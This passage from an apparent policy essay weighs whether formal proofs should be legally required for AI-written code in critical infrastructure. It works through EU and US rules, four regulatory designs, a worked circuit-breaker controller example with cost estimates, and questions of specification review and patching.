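The certificate is valid for five years. Infineon must monitor the chip and report vulnerabilities, and the office recommends a yearly reassessment for customers who need current results. The laboratory reused some results from the previous certification, as is common. Outside Europe, countries in the main Common Criteria agreement recognise the certificate only up to EAL2, so a buyer there may not get official recognition for most of the extra work.

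The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. A clamp function follows fixed rules, so it almost certainly isn't an AI system, even if an AI wrote it. The Act's explanatory text excludes systems whose rules come "solely" from "natural persons", so that exclusion may not cover AI-written rules. But nobody seems to have had such rules in mind, and the definition itself still depends on inference.

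The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can therefore be liable for damage from a defect even if an AI system wrote the faulty code.

### What became of US software attestation

The United States tried to use federal purchasing to improve software security. After a 2021 executive order, the White House budget office told agencies in 2022 to buy software only from producers that attested to secure development practices. The government published a standard form for this in March 2024. A senior person at the company had to sign a statement that the company protected its development systems, made a good-faith effort to secure its supply chain, kept records of where its code came from, and checked for vulnerabilities. The form didn't require companies to prove any program correct, and it had no question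 about AI. A company could have counted AI-written functions as its own internal code.

In January 2025, President Biden ordered a stricter system in which companies would also submit evidence for the government's cybersecurity agency to check. President Trump removed those provisions in June. The budget office withdrew the general attestation requirement in January 2026, criticising it as burdensome and unproven. Agencies may still use the form, but each one now decides what assurance it needs.

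This policy was weaker than the Cyber Resilience Act even while it was in force. It applied only to software that federal agencies bought, and a signature was usually enough to comply. The government withdrew it before anyone could find out whether it made software more secure. US companies that sell connected products in Europe will still have to meet the European requirements from December 2027, but no equivalent federal law covers a controller made for an American waterworks.

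## Would a formal assurance requirement for critical infrastructure be feasible?

A law requiring proof for all AI-written code in critical infrastructure isn't feasible yet, mainly because nobody has written down exactly what most of that code should do. A narrower requirement, to prove a few safety properties of small components, looks feasible now. By a rough estimate, this requirement would add about $175,000 to the cost of developing a controller that opens and closes breakers in an electricity substation.

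### Four designs

The broadest requirement would demand a proof for every piece of AI-written code in a critical system. Nobody seems to have drafted such a law, but some people want to build towards it. *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, from Atlas Computing, a non-profit that promotes formal verification, describes an architecture that could "allow and require AI to provide verifiable output". In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a similar idea, which he calls "vericoding". A person writes the specification, an AI system writes the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms the result.

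The closest thing to a policy proposal is *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026), written by two former Pentagon officials and a law lecturer. It calls for formal methods for essential code, whether written by a person or an AI system, at "Section 9" companies, where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. A task force of government and private experts would help the companies write this code, and those that couldn't switch immediately would start with programming languages that prevent memory errors. The plan's subsidies and tax credits are for network security, so the companies would presumably pay for most of the proof work. The proposal relies heavily on the HACMS helicopter trials, but the attackers in those trials gave a more mixed assessment in their own final report.

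A second design would require proof only of a few named properties in small critical components. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that proving only the parts people can define formally would still leave AI agents far fewer ways to exploit a system. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) identifies cryptographic libraries and communication interfaces as especially promising. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* also recommends starting with the systems where proof would bring the most immediate benefit, but none of the three documents asks for a legal mandate.

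Government purchasing is a third route, and the US military is already working on it. A Senate committee told the Pentagon to plan how to move formal methods from research into production. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, presented a draft with five levels of evidence that officials could write into contracts:

1. An automatically extracted description of the system's architecture
2. Automated descriptions of the valid inputs at every interface
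3. A certificate of memory safety
4. Models and proofs of stated properties
5. A specification of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against defined threats

The National Academies committee also wants the Pentagon to "strongly incentivize" formal methods for its most critical components, and recommends sending DARPA-funded engineers to a few programmes to build those components. *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and three defence bodies, urges customers generally to buy technology certified by a trusted third party, though it doesn't insist on formal proof. Lawfare observes, about the testing of AI models, that a voluntary scheme can work much like a rule when the federal government is the customer. But private utilities buy a lot of substation equipment, and federal contracts wouldn't bind them.

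The last design would limit liability or lower insurance premiums for manufacturers that publish proofs anyone can check. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) suggests that insurers could give a discount for signed proofs, though it concerns add-ons for AI agents. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that governments license independent verifiers whose findings insurers could use, with federal money available to cover catastrophic losses.

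These proposals leave many details open. The table fills them in with what seems the most plausible arrangement.

| Design | What it covers | Who pays | Who checks | After a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for all AI-written critical code | Every AI-written function | Manufacturers, then their customers | A regulator, which must review thousands of specifications | Every changed function needs a new proof |
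| Named properties | A few properties of small components | Manufacturers, which spread the cost over sales | Anyone can rerun the proof checker; independent engineers review the properties | Only changes to the component or its isolation need new evidence |
| Purchasing | Whatever the contract specifies | The buyer, through higher prices | The buyer's experts | The contract sets a deadline for an updated proof |
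| Liability or insurance relief | Whatever the manufacturer chooses to prove | Manufacturers, and injured people if the relief is too generous | Insurers, courts and outside experts | Relief lapses unless the manufacturer updates the proof |

Liability relief would be hard to scope, because a controller that has been proved unable to do something can do it only if one of the proof's assumptions fails. Relief that applied only while the assumptions held would therefore protect the manufacturer from almost nothing, and wider relief would excuse faults that the proof never covered. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, notes that advocates of software liability have focused mostly on defining what should trigger it or earn an exemption. A published proof would help with that definition by showing a court exactly what the manufacturer had promised. But the Institute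 for Law & AI warns that exempting AI companies is risky while so little is known about the size of the dangers and how well the safeguards work, and the same caution seems sensible here.

Insurance discounts avoid that problem, since the insurer still pays when something goes wrong. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that UL, the American product-testing laboratory, earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers pay UL now, and the article argues that this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. A substation blackout, however, harms thousands of people who had no say in choosing the controller, so discounts could support a requirement but probably couldn't replace one.

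### Three properties of a breaker controller

Circuit breakers are switches that can interrupt a very large current. Before a crew works on a power line, an operator opens the breaker and then closes an earthing switch, which connects the dead line to the ground. Closing the breaker while the earthing switch is still closed causes a short circuit and could kill someone. Many breakers contain a gas that puts out the electric arc formed when the contacts separate. If too much gas has leaked, opening or closing the breaker can destroy it.

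Suppose an AI system writes the controller's logic, which runs once every millisecond:

```
if gas < limit:
    open = no;   close = no;   backup = trip
else if trip:
    open = yes;  close = no;   backup = no
else:
    open = open_request;       backup = no
    close = close_request and earth == OPEN and not open_request
```

The `trip` signal comes from another device that has detected a fault on the line. The `backup` signal asks neighbouring breakers to cut the power instead. A regulator could require the manufacturer to prove three properties:

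1. The controller never sends a close command unless the sensor reports that the earthing switch is open.
2. It never sends an open or close command when the gas is below the limit.
3. When a trip signal arrives, it sends an open command in the same cycle or, if the gas is too low, asks for backup.

The proof covers the three branches in turn, as it did for the clamp function. Suppose the AI system had written `earth != CLOSED` instead of `earth == OPEN`. Tests with the earthing switch fully open and fully closed would pass. But a switch jammed halfway reports neither position, and the faulty program would let the breaker close. The proof of the first property would fail and expose the mistake.

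Writing the properties is also useful because it can reveal conflicts between them. A first draft of the third property might have required an open command whenever a trip signal arrives. No program could satisfy both that draft and the second property, because the gas might be low when the signal arrives. Engineers would have to decide what the program should do in that case before a real fault occurred.

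The three properties don't describe everything the controller should do. A controller that never moved the breaker would satisfy the first two. Another could satisfy all three and still black out the district, if it sent an open command whenever there was enough gas and otherwise followed the rules. An ordinary test would catch this immediately, so the manufacturer would still need tests.

Utilities already have rules for interlocking. The *Standard for Interlocking* (2023) from Energex, an Australian electricity distributor, has sections on gas lockout, preventing a breaker from closing, and earthed equipment. Researchers have also checked similar equipment with model checkers, tools that explore every state a model of the system can reach. VTT, a Finnish research centre, analysed a unit that switches to a standby supply when the voltage fails. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, built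 a tool for checking industrial controllers and released it publicly in 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022). A later case study, *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025), applied such checks to a safety-critical system for the German laboratory GSI.

### What stays outside the proof

All three properties concern the signals that enter and leave the controller. A crew's safety depends on a good deal more.

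| Outside the proof | What could go wrong | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A broken contact reports a closed earthing switch as open | A second sensor, or a mechanical lock between the two switches |
| Operators | A crew attaches a portable earthing cable that no sensor detects | Work permits and padlocks |
| Network | A trip signal arrives late, or an attacker sends a false one | Timing tests and authentication |
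| Old code | Existing software in the device overwrites the controller's memory | Isolation, for example with seL4 |
| The breaker | The mechanism jams after an open command | Maintenance and backup breakers |

The network also depends on configuration files that specify which device receives which signal. PAC World's *Digital Substations* reports that the files for real sites can exceed a million lines and are nearly impossible for people to analyse. One wrong entry could send the trip signal to the wrong breaker without invalidating the proof about the controller.

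The National Academies committee considered the gap between the model and its surroundings perhaps the most important limit of formal methods, and thought that software tied to physical equipment needed a separate study. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* acknowledges that much of the interaction between programs, operating systems and hardware is hard to model, and that proofs made with different tools can rarely be combined.

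A regulator can avoid some of this by choosing properties that don't depend on physics. For example, "No close command unless the sensor reports open" can be checked without a model of electricity, while "No crew member receives a shock" would need a model of everything in the table. *Formal Verification of Protection Functions for Power Distribution Networks* takes an intermediate approach and reports initial results from checking control logic together with a simplified model of the grid. This can reveal bad interactions, but only those the model can represent.

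### A rough price

The estimate below assumes the controller has 1,500 lines and an hour of skilled work costs $150. The rates for writing proofs come from seL4 (2.3 hours a line, without new tools) and from the AI-assisted proof of xv6 (0.25 hours a line). The hours for other work are guesses, and they are the same in both columns because no one has yet shown that AI can safely replace that work.

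| Work | Before AI | With AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the properties and assumptions with substation engineers | 300 hours | 300 hours |
| Isolating the controller from the device's other software | 300 hours | 300 hours |
| Writing the proofs | 3,450 hours | 375 hours |
| Independent review of the properties | 150 hours | 150 hours |
| Total | 4,200 hours | 1,125 hours |
| Cost | $630,000 | about $175,000, with $6,500 for computing |

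AI reduces the proof work by almost 90% but the total work by less than 75%, because two-thirds of the remaining hours are spent on specification, isolation and review. To recover the remaining cost of about $175,000, a manufacturer that sold 1,000 controllers would need to add about $175 to the price of each. A small supplier with 10 customers would need to charge each of them about $17,500 more, which could drive it out of the market.

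The proof work could take far fewer hours. SHOLIS, the British helicopter-landing system, needed less than six minutes of proof work per line. At that rate these proofs would have taken about 130 hours even before AI, though the SHOLIS team proved full behaviour only for its most critical code. The work could also take longer for an ordinary manufacturer, whose engineers lack the expertise of the two researchers who verified xv6.

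Galois is testing such estimates. As described in *High Voltage*, it is using funding from RAND to try to verify with AI about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program that encrypts network connections, including some in industrial control systems. The team hopes to do in days or weeks what used to take person-years, and promises to document the obstacles if it fails. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe similar work on cryptographic code already in use. Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that proving the mathematics behind its new cryptographic protocol took one to two times as long as writing the paper about it, and exposed a bug.

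### Old code that nobody specified

Most infrastructure runs on software that predates AI programmers. The National Academies committee writes that nothing can "magically" rewrite the hundreds of millions of lines of C and C++ in use, and that formal methods are hard to apply to code that wasn't designed for them. The trouble at Darlington and Sizewell B supports the second point.

Large size alone does not rule out formal proof. iFACTS, which British air traffic controllers have used since 2011, has 250,000 lines of code with proofs, and the committee thinks it may be the largest formally proven system ever built. By the end of the project, a tool could check its 150,000-plus verification conditions in about three hours. But its developers wrote it for proof from the start, in the restricted SPARK language, and had to set limits in advance, such as the maximum number of aircraft.

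Replacing one important part of an old system is more realistic than proving all of it. In early 2024 Amazon's cloud business replaced the program that checks whether each customer request is authorized. Engineers wrote the new version in Dafny, proved it correct, and translated it into readable Java. It handles more than a billion requests a second and answers three times faster than the old program. But few utilities have the expert staff or the huge number of real requests that Amazon had. Kramer and colleagues point to DARPA's V-SPELLS programme, which is developing tools to replace old software piece by piece with verified code. The military services were still testing the tools in January 2026.

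A requirement that covered only new components would leave the old code in place, and an attacker could use that instead. For the breaker controller, the manufacturer should therefore have to show that the device's other software can't change the controller's memory or send commands directly to the breaker. Without that evidence, the three proofs could all be valid and still do little to protect the breaker.

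### Who can review a specification?

Miyazono (2025) argues in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* that so little software comes with proofs partly because specialists are scarce, and expects AI to help fill the gap. Miyazono founded Atlas Computing and has an interest in that outcome. But the National Academies committee also found that most developers on the successful projects had a doctorate in a related field or were earning one. AI can now do much of the proving, so the scarce skill is writing the specification.

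A stronger objection, from Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, is that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program. This seems right, and it is a good reason to reject the broadest design. The objection matters less for the three breaker properties, which a substation engineer could read in a few minutes.

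Even a short specification can be wrong, though. Symbolic Software (2026) reports a mistake in the specification of one decompression function in libcrux, a verified cryptographic library. The company was in a public dispute with the library's maker, Cryspen, so it had a motive to look for faults, but others can easily check a specific error. Cryptographic standards define such functions exactly, whereas nobody has defined an acceptable breaker controller with the same precision.

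Training could widen the pool of reviewers. Kramer and colleagues quote Amazon engineers who learned TLA+, a language for describing system designs, well enough to get useful results in two to three weeks. Reading a specification should take less training than writing one. A regulator could also commission one set of properties for all breaker controllers and have a few experts review it once, so that each manufacturer would not have to hire its own. Like the protection profiles of Common Criteria, the shared set would not cover any danger that its writers overlooked.

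### Should AI authorship trigger the rule?

A regulator usually can't tell from a finished program who wrote it. Programmers edit suggestions from AI tools and mix them with their own work. If an engineer rewrites a third of an AI-written function, it isn't clear whether a rule for AI-written code should still apply. A manufacturer could also avoid an expensive proof by asking an employee to retype the code and sign for it, in which case the rule would make record-keeping worse.

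An assurance rule based on possible harm would be fairer and easier to enforce than one that applied only to AI-written code. A breaker that closes on an earthed line is equally dangerous whoever made the mistake, and AI can write proofs for human code too. Aviation and industrial safety standards already set the level of evidence according to possible harm. The best argument for singling out AI is speed. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* says that what works at human pace "may not survive AI pace".

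Information about AI use would still help an examiner decide where to look. The manufacturer could disclose which model wrote the program, whether a separate person or model wrote the specification, and who reviewed it. Companies would have less reason to hide their use of AI if a false answer carried a penalty and an honest one didn't bring extra proof obligations.

### Urgent patches

AI tools can now find software flaws quickly and cheaply, but they don't fix all of them. Kramer and colleagues report that the AI systems in a recent DARPA contest identified 77% of the flaws planted in the test software and patched 61% of the ones they identified, which left more than half of the planted flaws unpatched.

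Atlas Computing warns that AI tools may become able to write patches and attacks at the same time, which would favour attackers because patches take time to deploy and don't protect a system until they are installed.

Galois argues for proof because patching has limits, and a flaw that a proof rules out never needs a patch. But the danger of delay is also a reason to avoid slow approval. If a utility had to wait months for a new certificate before installing a patch, as buyers of certified encryption often do, attackers would have months to exploit a publicly known flaw.

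Until recently, proof made this problem worse. ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024) explains that developers had to rewrite proofs whenever the code or the specification changed. For xv6, AI agents repaired the proofs in a median of 35 minutes. A rule for the breaker controller could take advantage of this by treating patches differently:

- If a patch changes only software outside the controller and leaves its isolation intact, the proofs still hold and the utility can install it after ordinary tests.
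- If a patch changes the controller and the checker accepts a repaired proof of the same three properties, the utility can install it without waiting for an official's approval.
- If the repaired proof isn't ready, or the patch changes a property or an assumption, the utility can install it in an emergency. The manufacturer then has a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to supply the missing proof or get the change reviewed.

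Most patches would probably fall under the first rule, because the controller is a small part of the device's software. This is a large advantage over requiring proof for all AI-written code, where almost every patch would need a new proof. A manufacturer could abuse the emergency rule by calling every change urgent, but publishing each exception and its deadline would at least make that visible. A mechanical lock between the breaker and the earthing switch would protect the crew in the meantime.

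### How far does the comparison with aviation go?

Several recent proposals for governing AI borrow from aviation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that Anthropic has proposed an FAA-style testing regime for advanced AI. Most of these proposals concern AI systems themselves, but some of the ideas suit AI-written code better because it is ordinary software with a fixed meaning.

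In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Christo Zietsman concedes that aviation's methods do not work for AI systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. Zietsman proposes applying them instead to the documents that instruct those systems. Each document would link its claims to evidence, define what evidence is good enough and state when its approval expires. In a companion study, 37% of such documents were inadequate by the standard of a framework that Zietsman also promotes.

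The idea of expiry works well for the breaker controller. Under the aviation rules for tools, even a small change requires new evidence if it affects what people rely on the tool for. Replacing `==` with `!=` changes one character and breaks the first safety property, while reformatting the whole program changes every line and breaks nothing. A proof checker can tell these cases apart mechanically in code, but there is no such test for a document in English.

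Levy and Perl (2026) draw a different lesson from aviation in *Bounding the Black Box*. They want a public authority to set an acceptable probability of failure for an AI system, and a separate statistical test to show whether the system meets it. This separation is sensible for infrastructure too, because society should decide how much risk to accept and leave engineers to measure it.

Their use of aviation's numbers is less convincing. They cite the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours as evidence that regulators can set measurable thresholds for complex systems. But aviation authorities don't measure software against that limit, and Rushby doubted that the evidence they ask for is enough to achieve it. Testing can't demonstrate it either. If failures occur at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that r is below one in a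 billion, a tester would need

T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 billion hours

without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one controller, or 340 years for a thousand running side by side.

The statistical test also treats failures as random accidents, and Levy and Perl state that it doesn't measure the risk from attackers. In a substation, an attacker may search for the one input that makes the breaker close at the wrong moment. A proof covers every input, including that one, as long as its assumptions hold.

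The comparison with aviation is weakest on institutions. The FAA can rely on a few large manufacturers for much of the checking, but infrastructure has no equivalent group of companies. Kramer and colleagues point out that state regulators oversee most electricity distribution and water supply in the United States. Few of these regulators are likely to employ anyone who can read a formal specification. The paper proposes a federal law to extend cybersecurity rules to these sectors, at first only for the Section 9 companies. That limit would keep the number of firms manageable, but it would leave out small waterworks, which are probably least able to check what they buy.
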